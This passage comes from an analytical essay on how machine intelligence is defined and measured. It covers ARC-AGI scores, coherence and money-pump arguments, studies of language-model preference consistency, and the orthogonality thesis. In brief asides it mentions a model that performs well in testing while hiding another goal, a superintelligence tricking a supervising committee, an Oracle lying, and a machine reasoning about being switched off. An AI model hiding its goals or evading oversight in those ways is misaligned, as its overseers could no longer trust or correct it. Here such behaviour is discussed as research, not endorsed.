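Since nobody can compute the formula, Chollet also proposed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. The puzzles are meant to need only basic ideas that nearly all people have, such as objects, counting and symmetry. Chollet hoped that keeping prior knowledge roughly equal and examples few would make the score reflect how efficiently the test-taker learns.

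ARC-AGI-2 used harder puzzles of the same type. ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, puts an agent into small turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. The agent has to explore, work out what counts as winning and plan how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, defines intelligence as efficiency and measures it by the number of actions an agent needs the first time it plays a game. Fewer actions mean less data and less exposure to risk, and researchers can count actions the same way for people and machines. But the measure doesn't count thinking, so an agent can compute for an hour between moves without lowering its score.

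When the test appeared, every leading model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had nearly solved it, though its score depended on the software connecting it to the game. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. It scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own features for preserving its earlier reasoning and condensing long histories.

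Later models show the same gap. The figures for them come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Standard software | Provider's own memory features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score with the standard software, 81.2%. Top scores on the older tests are nearly at the maximum too. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

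GPT-6 Astra's run with the standard software cost about $26,000, and its best run with OpenAI's features cost about $19,000. With the standard software, the model cost less to run at its highest reasoning setting than at a very low one, which cost about $38,000 and scored 17.5%. ARC Prize paid its human players about $12.78 for each game they attempted, before bonuses, and most of that was for their time. Electricity equal to the energy their brains used would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game.

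### Efficient learning or heavy preparation?

On the measure that ARC-AGI-3 was built around, GPT-6 Astra learns more efficiently than people. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and for each level ARC Prize took the median number of actions among the players who completed it. With OpenAI's memory features and maximum thinking, the model used fewer actions than this median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected machines to need far more exploration than people, even when they succeeded.

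Some of the improvement since March came from fixing the models' memory. In July, OpenAI found that two settings, one that retained the model's reasoning and one that condensed its history, tripled the score of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in one game, no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the settings on. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly, so the early scores probably understated how well the models could learn.

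Chollet would still ask about priors. Counting actions measures experience within a game but ignores what the model learned earlier. His formula includes earlier learning, but only the information that bears on the task. When a model attempts a puzzle about coloured blocks, the formula doesn't lower its score for having read a trillion words about history and cookery, but lowers it a great deal for practice on thousands of similar puzzles. Applying the formula therefore requires knowing how much of the training data resembled the test, not just how much data there was, and the developers of the leading models haven't published enough to show that.

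There are signs that the puzzles in the earlier tests resemble the models' training data. ARC Prize noticed in 2025 that models used the puzzles' standard colour code in their reasoning although nobody had told them the code. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, warn of "knowledge-dependent overfitting", in which a model does well on new puzzles because its training covered that kind of puzzle thoroughly. Keeping the test puzzles secret does not prevent this, because developers can generate any number of similar ones to train on.

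The preparation is easier to see in the competition entries, because their builders describe it. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, reports a score of 75.56 on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-3, using one graphics card for nine hours. Frieder's system trains no weights on the test games. Its agents try short series of actions, then record the rules they confirm and the guesses they rule out in files they can consult later. This is learning on the spot by any ordinary standard, but the system starts from a language model with 176 billion parameters. Frieder also compressed the model, trained a helper on records of earlier runs and designed the routine the agents use to test their guesses. Frieder attributes the result to the combination of many such choices.

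Other entries rely on far less. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* (Vakde) describes a small neural network that starts untrained. It learns for an hour and a half from the puzzles' own examples, including those of the test puzzles, and scores 44% on the public version of ARC-AGI-1 but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a program that uses no neural network and searches for short rules that explain the examples. It scores 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at $0.000035 each. The program has priors too, because it relies on pattern-finders that Case and Danger wrote by hand, but anyone can read them and see how much they contain.

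Systems with similar scores can therefore use very different amounts of resources. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the tests, found efficiency gaps of more than a thousandfold between such systems. A score alone is weak evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense, which is why ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost, though cost per task excludes the cost of training.

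I think the leading models do learn new games of this kind quickly, but nobody knows how much of that ability came from practising on similar games. It's also unclear when to start counting a language model's experience. Its training counts as experience if we start from its random initial weights, but as part of its priors if we start from the day of its release. On the first count, it has had vastly more experience than any person. The problem is milder for people, but it still arises because evolution and childhood prepare them for a world of objects and goals.

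The tests may also be too narrow to support conclusions about intelligence in general. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), warns that a benchmark built on one class of puzzles may measure aptitude for that class. ARC Prize largely agrees. It said from the start that solving ARC-AGI-3 wouldn't prove a system was an AGI, and it notes that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite endings. According to Faisal, the foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

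### Measuring machines by human abilities

Another way to address the narrowness of any one test is to use the whole range of abilities that psychologists measure in people. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its cognitive abilities. Omohundro co-wrote the paper, although his own definition of intelligence is about achieving goals.

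The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which of people's test results correlate. It places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten abilities that a machine without a body could have and gave each a maximum of 10%, so a machine that scores 100% in total counts as AGI.

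| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

The scores no longer reflect the best models, but researchers still use them. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) takes its figures for machine abilities from the same table.

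This approach shows where a system is weak, but adding the ten scores together hides those weaknesses, just as a single score for achievement or learning would. Multiplying the scores instead, on the grounds that a mind needs all ten abilities, would give GPT-5 a total of zero, because it stored no long-term memories. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice rather than a finding about intelligence, much like the weights Legg and Hutter gave to environments.

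A more serious problem is that the tests may not measure the same thing in machines as in people. People hear and read broadly similar amounts, so those who learn faster end up knowing more words, and a large vocabulary is decent evidence of intelligence. It is poor evidence in a machine trained on much of the internet. Hendrycks and colleagues would give the same mark to the slow learner and the fast learner in the earlier example, and to the system with the solution built in.

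The memory score comes closest to what Wang had in mind. A model that stores nothing between conversations can adapt to a user within a conversation, but the next day it has no memory of that user and makes the same mistakes again. Developers can give it files to write in, as Frieder did. Whether it has learned anything then depends on whether the files count as part of the system or part of its surroundings, and neither Wang's definition nor Chollet's specifies the boundary between the two.

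## Does greater intelligence bring more coherent goals?

If intelligence is skill at achieving objectives, one might expect more intelligent systems to have more consistent preferences, until their choices looked like those of an agent maximising a single utility function. Omohundro predicts this for machines that improve themselves, because inconsistent preferences waste resources. Bostrom thinks a very intelligent agent could leave some of its inconsistencies uncorrected. Two objections suggest that nobody can prove the prediction mathematically. Experiments on language models have given mixed results.

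### Every agent maximises something

The prediction rules out very little until someone specifies what the utility function can depend on. In *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that if the function can depend on everything an agent ever does, any behaviour maximises some utility function.

For any policy, there is a utility function that gives a history 1 if every action in it is the one the policy prescribes, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy always gets the maximum utility of 1. A robot that only twitches therefore maximises a utility function that gives 1 to histories in which it only twitches. The robot is coherent, but it has none of the drives that Omohundro described. For example, it would not resist being unplugged, because a history in which it resisted would get 0.

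Omohundro describes an agent that wastes fuel by driving from Chicago to New York to Memphis and back to Chicago. The same trick can make this driving rational, because the agent's utility function could give the highest value to a life spent driving that loop. Someone who sees only the driving can't tell whether the agent has circular preferences or values the loop itself.

The obvious reply is to restrict the utility function to outcomes, such as where the agent ends up and how much fuel it has left. An agent that drives in circles then uses up fuel and gets nowhere. With this restriction the prediction rules out some behavior, but the restriction is an extra premise that needs its own support. For many AI systems, the way they are trained provides some of that support. A company that rewards a coding agent for programs that pass their tests is grading results, so an agent that kept undoing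 its own work would score badly and training would tend to remove the habit. That is a good reason to expect systems trained this way to care about outcomes, but it depends on how people train them rather than on intelligence itself.

Another restriction is to count only utility functions that are simpler than the behaviour they explain. Yudkowsky's test for whether a stone has a goal works this way. The twitching robot fails it, since its utility function only restates its policy.

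The research group AI Impacts, in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, accepts that coherence is logically consistent with any behaviour, but considers how an agent changes as it becomes more coherent. If a machine starts with conflicting preferences about outcomes, removing the conflicts would probably leave it with more consistent preferences about outcomes, not with an arbitrary preference for something like twitching. AI Impacts concedes that this pressure towards coherence may be too weak to matter.

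### Agents that can't rank everything

Another objection concerns completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, disputes a claim that AI safety researchers had repeated for about fifteen years. They said certain theorems prove that an agent must either act as if it maximised expected utility or risk losing things it values for nothing in return. Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found that none of them proves this.

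Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't involve losses. The arguments about bets that guarantee a loss constrain an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does connect avoiding bad policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Omohundro's derivation also leaves out completeness.

An agent can lack a preference between two things in two ways. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If someone is indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg will make that person prefer the egg. If the person still has no preference, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, which completeness rules out.

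Gaps seem to leave an agent open to loss. Let A be the egg with a dollar, A-minus the egg alone, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A-minus and can't rank B against either. It starts with A, and someone offers to swap A for B and then B for A-minus. The agent's preferences don't rule out either swap, but if it makes both, it loses a dollar. An agent that was indifferent between A and B would avoid this loss, because it would prefer B to A-minus and refuse the second swap.

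Under Thornley's solution, the agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up A for B, it refuses A-minus and keeps B. This doesn't go against its preferences, since it never preferred A-minus to B.

The rule never forces the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose it gives up A in order to choose between B and a new option, C, and this time B is worse than A. The rule then requires it to take C, which would be a problem only if C were worse than B. But then both B and C would be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A. If the agent loses out because it didn't know what was coming, Thornley attributes the loss to its ignorance, not its preferences.

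The philosopher Johan Gustafsson defends all four axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). He argues that a preference is irrational if, in some possible situation, it would lead an otherwise rational agent to pay for something it could have kept for free, even though the agent knew in advance which trades it would be offered. Thornley answers that the trades above allow the agent to lose but don't force it to, and that Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness. Gustafsson is also describing what rationality requires, which may not be a good guide to what machines will do.

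Doody's *Opaque Sweetening and Transitivity* makes a more troublesome argument. It starts from the attractive principle that if option A never does worse than option B, an agent shouldn't prefer B. Doody argues that any plausible decision theory for agents with gaps will violate transitivity if it obeys this principle. Thornley's argument for the rule relies on transitivity, so if Doody is right, an agent with gaps has to give up either the principle or the guarantee that Thornley's rule never goes against its preferences.

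The rule also makes the agent's choices depend on its past. If it started with the album, it may accept the egg alone, but if it gave up the egg and the dollar to get the album, it won't accept the egg. No utility function over outcomes describes both choices. A utility function over histories does, but by that standard the twitching robot is coherent too.

This leaves open whether advanced machines will have incomplete or circular preferences, so anyone who expects greater intelligence to bring coherence needs evidence about real systems.

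### Asking people to rank ants, companies and chatbots

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed that more intelligent things behave less coherently. He called this the hot mess theory and tested it with a small survey. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026), a paper he co-wrote, describes how the survey worked.

Four of the 15 participants listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions. Five others ranked all 60 by intelligence, and the remaining six ranked them by coherence. Those six judged how well a single fixed utility function could explain each entity's behaviour, and to what degree the entity was not "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior". Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell the participants his hypothesis, and he randomised the order of the list for each of them.

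The higher one group ranked something for intelligence, the lower the other group tended to rank it for coherence. This held separately for living creatures, AI models and institutions.

With so few participants, the survey mainly records what some people believe. A beetle may seem single-minded because people know little about its life, while many have read about governments whose departments work against each other. Participants were also told to rank intelligence by capability and ignore how effectively each thing used it. Under Russell's definition, constantly undermining itself makes something less intelligent, so the survey may have found a negative relationship between intelligence and coherence partly because it defined intelligence differently.

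According to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein suggested that something's effective capability toward an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. An institution with a capability of 100 that applies 20% of it coherently would have an effective capability of 20, while an insect with a capability of 5 that applies 90% coherently would have only 4.5. More intelligence could therefore make something both messier and more effective, so Sohl-Dickstein didn't conclude that intelligent hot messes are harmless.

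### Do a model's choices fit one ranking?

Language models can answer thousands of questions about what they prefer, so researchers can check whether the answers are consistent. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and asked each model which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer.

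Models don't always give the same answer twice, so Mazeika and colleagues fitted a utility function with some randomness in it. Each outcome x has an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. The more of a model's choices this formula predicts, the more coherent the model is by this measure.

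Models that scored higher on a general knowledge test had more coherent preferences. Their preferences were less often circular. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models produced one in fewer than 1%. The value that more capable models placed on a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results, as expected utility theory requires. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

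These results are striking, but they concern what models say they would choose, and those choices have no consequences for the model. A model that had only learned from its training text that most people would rather get a pet parrot than lose a leg would also produce few cycles. Forced choices can also hide gaps in a model's preferences. Mazeika and colleagues took larger models' more decisive choices as a sign of completeness. By Thornley's account, the real test is instead whether slightly improving one option changes the choice.

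*Incoherent Values?* (2026) reports something close to that test. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar took outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list and wrote six variations on each, three better and three worse, to make a ladder of seven steps. A ladder about a damaged coral reef might run from continued decline to full recovery. They discarded ladders whose order was unclear, which left 100. They then compared every step with the same 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each, swapping the order of the two options half the time.

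If a model chooses the partly recovered reef over a new library, it should also choose the fully recovered reef over the library. Ajayi and colleagues therefore measured how often a model's preference for the ladder's outcome stayed the same or rose at every step up the ladder. The average across 16 model versions was 59.5%. But when the models compared two steps of the same ladder directly, they chose the better one about 97% of the time.

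| Model | Preference never falls, reasoning off | Preference never falls, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The middle-sized GPT-5.4 model was more coherent than the largest one, so coherence didn't rise steadily with size. Letting a model reason before it answered raised the score for five of the six models in the table, with the largest gain for the smallest GPT-5.4 model. With reasoning on, the models averaged 89% on ladders about life and species but only 39% on personal freedom and 43% on religion. Ajayi and colleagues suggest that the training text contains more genuine disagreement about those last two subjects.

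The measure counts even a single small dip as a failure, which is harsh given that a smooth curve accounted for about 93% of the variation in the average model's choices. It is also lenient, because a preference that never changes counts as a success. Opus 4.6 had the highest score in the study, yet its curves were unusually flat. With reasoning on, it showed a reliable trend in only 58% of comparisons, the lowest figure for any model. Some curves may be flat because the other statement was so much better or worse that no step could change the choice. Others may reflect the kind of gap Thornley describes, which would make Opus 4.6's preferences less complete than its score suggests.

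### One ranking or several?

A model may also be inconsistent because it has several rankings and switches between them. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested this idea on seven models with freely available weights. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and each model saw every pair in both orders and in four wordings.

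A mixture of consistent rankings can produce a cycle. Suppose a model uses each of three rankings a third of the time: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. It will choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. Voting theorists have known for centuries that a group of consistent voters can produce the same result.

Chawla and colleagues tested whether simple randomness could explain the models' choices. If a model has a single ranking and the same kind of noise affects every item, then a model that chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must choose A over C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule too often for chance to explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same.

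This doesn't quite refute Mazeika and colleagues. Under their formula, some outcomes can have noisier utilities than others, so choices can break the rule without any change of ranking. Outright cycles are harder to explain with the formula. In the car dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

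Chawla and colleagues then estimated how many rankings each model used, weighting each ranking by how often the model used it. For the car dilemmas, the estimate was 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B. Gemma 4 was more unified on the dilemmas than the older and smaller Gemma 3 12B, whose estimate was 1.9, but less unified on jokes, where the estimates were 3.1 for Gemma 4 and 1.0 for Gemma 3.

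*Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reached a different conclusion about the cause. It tested five models on 12 sets of moral dilemmas, which varied in seriousness and order of presentation. In 36 of the 60 combinations of model and set, the model's choices fitted a single ranking of moral principles, though no model's choices did so in all 12 sets. But the study found little sign that models were drawing on several consistent rankings, since no model's choices fitted that pattern in most of its sets. The two studies used different models and dilemmas, and Chawla and colleagues asked only whether several rankings predict choices better than one, which they could do without fitting the choices exactly.

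Models look far more consistent when the options come with numbers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) had models choose between investment portfolios. On a scale where 1 means no cycles, they scored from 0.957 for the small Qwen 3 8B to 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's leading models. All the models did worst on a different condition, which requires that adding a third portfolio not change a model's choice between the first two. A model can therefore avoid cycles almost entirely and still let irrelevant options affect its decisions.

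### Consistent errors and random ones

Hägele and colleagues looked at what models do when they fail. A model that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while a hot mess should go wrong in a different way each time. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and split the total error into two parts:

Error = Bias² + Variance

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the correct one, and variance is how much its results differ from each other. The measure of incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes cancel out on average.

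The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. On tasks where models reasoned for longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of the error. For one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt.

Harder questions take longer and also lead to more guessing, which could explain this pattern. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that the comparison is therefore inconclusive. Hägele and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were about as accurate but considerably more incoherent. However, an attempt may run long because something has already gone wrong. When the researchers themselves gave models a larger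 reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Model size had mixed effects on coherence. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy general knowledge questions, but on the hardest ones incoherence stayed level or rose, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but their bias shrank much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

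The measure has an awkward feature: it can rate a model as more incoherent as the model gets better at a task. Suppose a repair in the software task has one test, which the model passes with probability p. The error is 1 − p, the bias term is (1 − p)² and the variance is p(1 − p), so incoherence, the variance as a share of the error, is p.

| Chance of passing | Error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
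|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

By this measure, a model that always fails is perfectly coherent, and it becomes less coherent as it improves. The measure doesn't apply to a model that never fails. Some of the extra incoherence of larger models on hard tasks could come from the way the measure is calculated, because a larger model sometimes succeeds where a smaller one never does. The calculation can't easily explain the effect of longer reasoning, since models pass less often on the tasks that take them longest, which would make them score as more coherent.

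*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* similarly complains that a rock is extremely coherent by this definition. It also objects that the definition measures variance's share of the error rather than the total error. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as very incoherent, even if it rarely erred. Sohl-Dickstein replied that such a model would put people in a much better position, and that he trusts measured trends more than thought experiments about superintelligence. His reply is reasonable, but the trends come from models that newer ones had overtaken by the end of 2026.

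The critique's other, more important objection is that Hägele and colleagues' tests mostly leave out a model that behaves well during testing because it is hiding some other goal. Such a model might give excellent answers, and we could learn nothing about that goal from its few mistakes. Hägele and colleagues warn that bias could come to dominate if developers train a model on the wrong objective. As models became more capable, their other errors would shrink, but the gap between what developers rewarded and what they wanted, which is Russell's concern about fixed objectives, would remain.

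### What would settle it

These studies use "coherence" to mean different things, as *From drift to hot mess failures variance in long horizon* points out. It reports that Sohl-Dickstein later suggested a narrower name for what Hägele and colleagues measured, something like consistency of errors across attempts.

One machine could easily score well on some of these measures and badly on others. A coding agent might rank every outcome consistently, so Mazeika and colleagues would find no cycles in its preferences. If it solved a hard problem on half its attempts, its incoherence on that problem would be 50%. If it were cheerful with one user and stern with another, people asked to rank it might call it a hot mess. Yet it could be trying just as hard on every attempt to make the tests pass.

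A decisive experiment would have to connect what a system says it prefers with what it does when it must give up one thing it values to get another. Researchers would decide beforehand what the utility function could depend on, such as the results of a task but not the route to them, because otherwise some function would fit any behaviour. They would estimate the function from choices in some situations and use it to predict actions in new and much longer tasks that required such trade-offs. They would also improve some options slightly to reveal any gaps in the system's preferences. The models would need to have similar training but differ in capability, and each would face tasks that it could complete about half the time, so that stronger models didn't look more or less coherent just because they found the work easier.

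If a single utility function predicted the actions and failures of more capable models better than those of less capable ones, that would be strong evidence that intelligence brings coherence. If the predictions didn't improve with capability, or if each new setting needed a new utility function, the hot mess theory would look much more likely.

Omohundro could still say that neither result tested his prediction, which is about machines that redesign themselves. To test it, researchers would have to let a system with known inconsistencies edit its own instructions or train its successor, take away some of its resources for each change, and count how many of the inconsistencies it still repaired.

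## Can intelligence be separated from judgement about goals?

A machine's goals could be consistent and still be pointless or cruel. Whether such a machine could also be highly intelligent depends partly on what "intelligent" means. In a thin sense, intelligence is skill at pursuing whatever goals one has, which includes predicting, planning and choosing actions. A thicker sense adds the ability to assess the goals themselves, so an agent that planned brilliantly for a worthless end would lack part of intelligence. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis relies on the thin sense. His critics think that anything clever enough to endanger humanity would also be able to see that its goal was worthless, and might then give it up.

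### The man who ignores Tuesdays

The usual example for separating intelligence from judgement about goals is Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. He has no false beliefs about how much it will hurt, so more information wouldn't change his preference. Bostrom allows that he may be insensitive to some "objective reason", but that would not be a failure of planning.

The man seems open to a kind of exploitation, though better planning would prevent it without making him care about Tuesdays. Suppose he has a painful treatment booked for Wednesday, and the clinic charges $20 to change the date. On Monday he would pay to move it to Tuesday. On Tuesday, once it starts to hurt, he would pay another $20 to put the rest off until Wednesday. He has then spent $40 and still faces a painful Wednesday. A good planner would foresee this on Monday and either choose a clinic that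 doesn't allow late changes or keep his money. What he cares about would still be odd, but only the thick notion counts that against his intelligence.

The example shows that intelligence can be separated from judgement about goals in a case we can describe, but not that a mind far more capable than ours would keep such a preference. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay by a moral realist, similarly argues that it proves little to imagine a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a brilliant machine whose only goal is to make paperclips.

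### Whether beliefs can motivate

The blog post *Superintelligence 9* gives the name "motivating belief objection" to the argument that a sufficiently intelligent agent would learn the moral facts and that knowing them would make it act morally.

The last step fails under Hume's theory of motivation. The belief that it is raining leads someone to take an umbrella only if they want to stay dry. Likewise, the belief that lying is wrong would keep a machine honest only if it already wanted to avoid doing wrong.

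One of Bostrom's replies to people who reject Hume's theory is that a moral belief could lose to a stronger desire. A smoker, for example, may sincerely think he ought to quit for his children's sake, feel some pull to do so, and still light another cigarette. Another reply is that a theory about human beliefs and desires may not apply to a machine that simply searches through plans and carries out the one that would produce the most paperclips.

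Critics focus most on his remaining reply, that a skilled planner might never acquire moral beliefs. "The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True" argues that a machine able to take over the world would have to know calculus and would know that there can't be married bachelors, and that if it could discover such abstract truths, it could discover moral ones too. This comparison is weaker than it looks. A machine with faulty calculus will build things that fall down, and it will learn from those failures that something is wrong. A paperclip maker with mistaken ethics gets no such correction, because its factories run equally well. To predict people, it would need to know what they believe about right and wrong, but it could know that without forming any view on whether they were correct.

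### Arguments from building such a machine

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong treats the orthogonality thesis as a claim about which machines are possible. He leaves moral realism aside because philosophers can't settle it by observation. He also narrows the thesis by excluding goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that would take five planets' worth of material to write down.

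His first argument starts with AIXI, which pursues any reward it is given but could never exist. An AIXI-like agent could be asked to design the best machine that could exist in our world for pursuing some goal G. If it succeeds, a capable machine with goal G is possible, even though its designer isn't. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore say that, for some G, a designer with unlimited intelligence and time would fail. They must also say that a rich human society determined to achieve G couldn't pursue it effectively, which Armstrong thinks contradicts everything we know about people.

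Another argument is that people will work hard for goals they don't share. Someone with a gun to their head will apply all their ability to whatever the gunman wants. Armstrong suggests putting the roles of gunman and victim into one machine. A clever part values its own survival, and a simple part measures progress towards a goal G and erases the clever part if progress stops. The simple part needs only to measure progress, and the machine as a whole pursues G.

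His best argument uses an Oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about what would happen. Suppose a machine of ordinary ability has the goal of making as many bricks as possible. It uses the Oracle to predict how many bricks each of its plans would produce, then carries out the plan with the highest number. Together, the two systems form a superintelligent brick maker. Anyone who denies that this is possible must also deny that anyone could build an Oracle, even though every superintelligent agent must be able to predict the results of its own actions.

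A critic could answer that an Oracle might recognise a vile project and refuse to help, or lie. Armstrong excludes this by stipulating that its answers are accurate. He also concedes that a related scheme, in which a committee of human-level machines supervises a superintelligent one, would fail if the superintelligence could trick any committee. The Oracle argument still shifts the burden of proof to critics, who have to explain why a machine that can forecast the results of a plan would lose that ability when asked about a bad one.

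Armstrong distinguishes two ways the thesis could be false for machines that people build. Under "convergence", they would all end up with one of a few goals. He thinks this is very unlikely, because designers with other goals would try to prevent it, and so would a machine improving itself. Under "incompleteness", a weaker claim, machines could not have goals from some large categories. His arguments against this claim are less strong, and he says they make the thesis more likely to hold for machines we could build but don't prove it.

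### The charge of equivocation

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept that orthogonality holds for the thin notion of intelligence but deny that it supports the usual warning about AI. They reconstruct the warning as an argument with two premises.

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

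The conclusion is that superintelligent AI poses an existential risk to humanity. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The first is about general intelligence, which covers the whole range of human abilities and more. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. The argument would then be invalid for the same reason as "feathers are light, and what is light can't be dark, so feathers can't be dark".

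They try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second becomes doubtful. A person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether that was worth doing and stop. A machine that exceeds people in nearly every domain should be able to do the same.

If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first becomes doubtful. AlphaGo plays Go far better than people do and threatens nobody, because it deals only with the board. To be dangerous, a Go machine would have to consider things outside the game and realise, for example, that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to widen the frame of a problem as a mark of general intelligence. They then ask why a machine that could realise this would not also realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

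Widening the frame can mean considering new means or judging the end itself. A Go machine that considers robbing a bank to bribe its opponent does only the first, because it considers the robbery only as a way to win the game. Müller and Cannon's own illustration also concerns means. They contrast a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. The general is still choosing means, though she would be judging ends if she asked whether the war was worth winning.

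Both premises therefore seem to work if "intelligence" means instrumental skill across a very wide range of situations, which is close to what Legg and Hutter set out to measure. Häggström (2021) reaches the same conclusion in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, where he says he would find it hard to name any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal.

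That answers the objection that the argument is invalid, but Müller and Cannon's question is still a reason to doubt the second premise. A machine with such broad skills would understand ethics at least as well as people do and could think about its own final goal.

### Reflecting without changing

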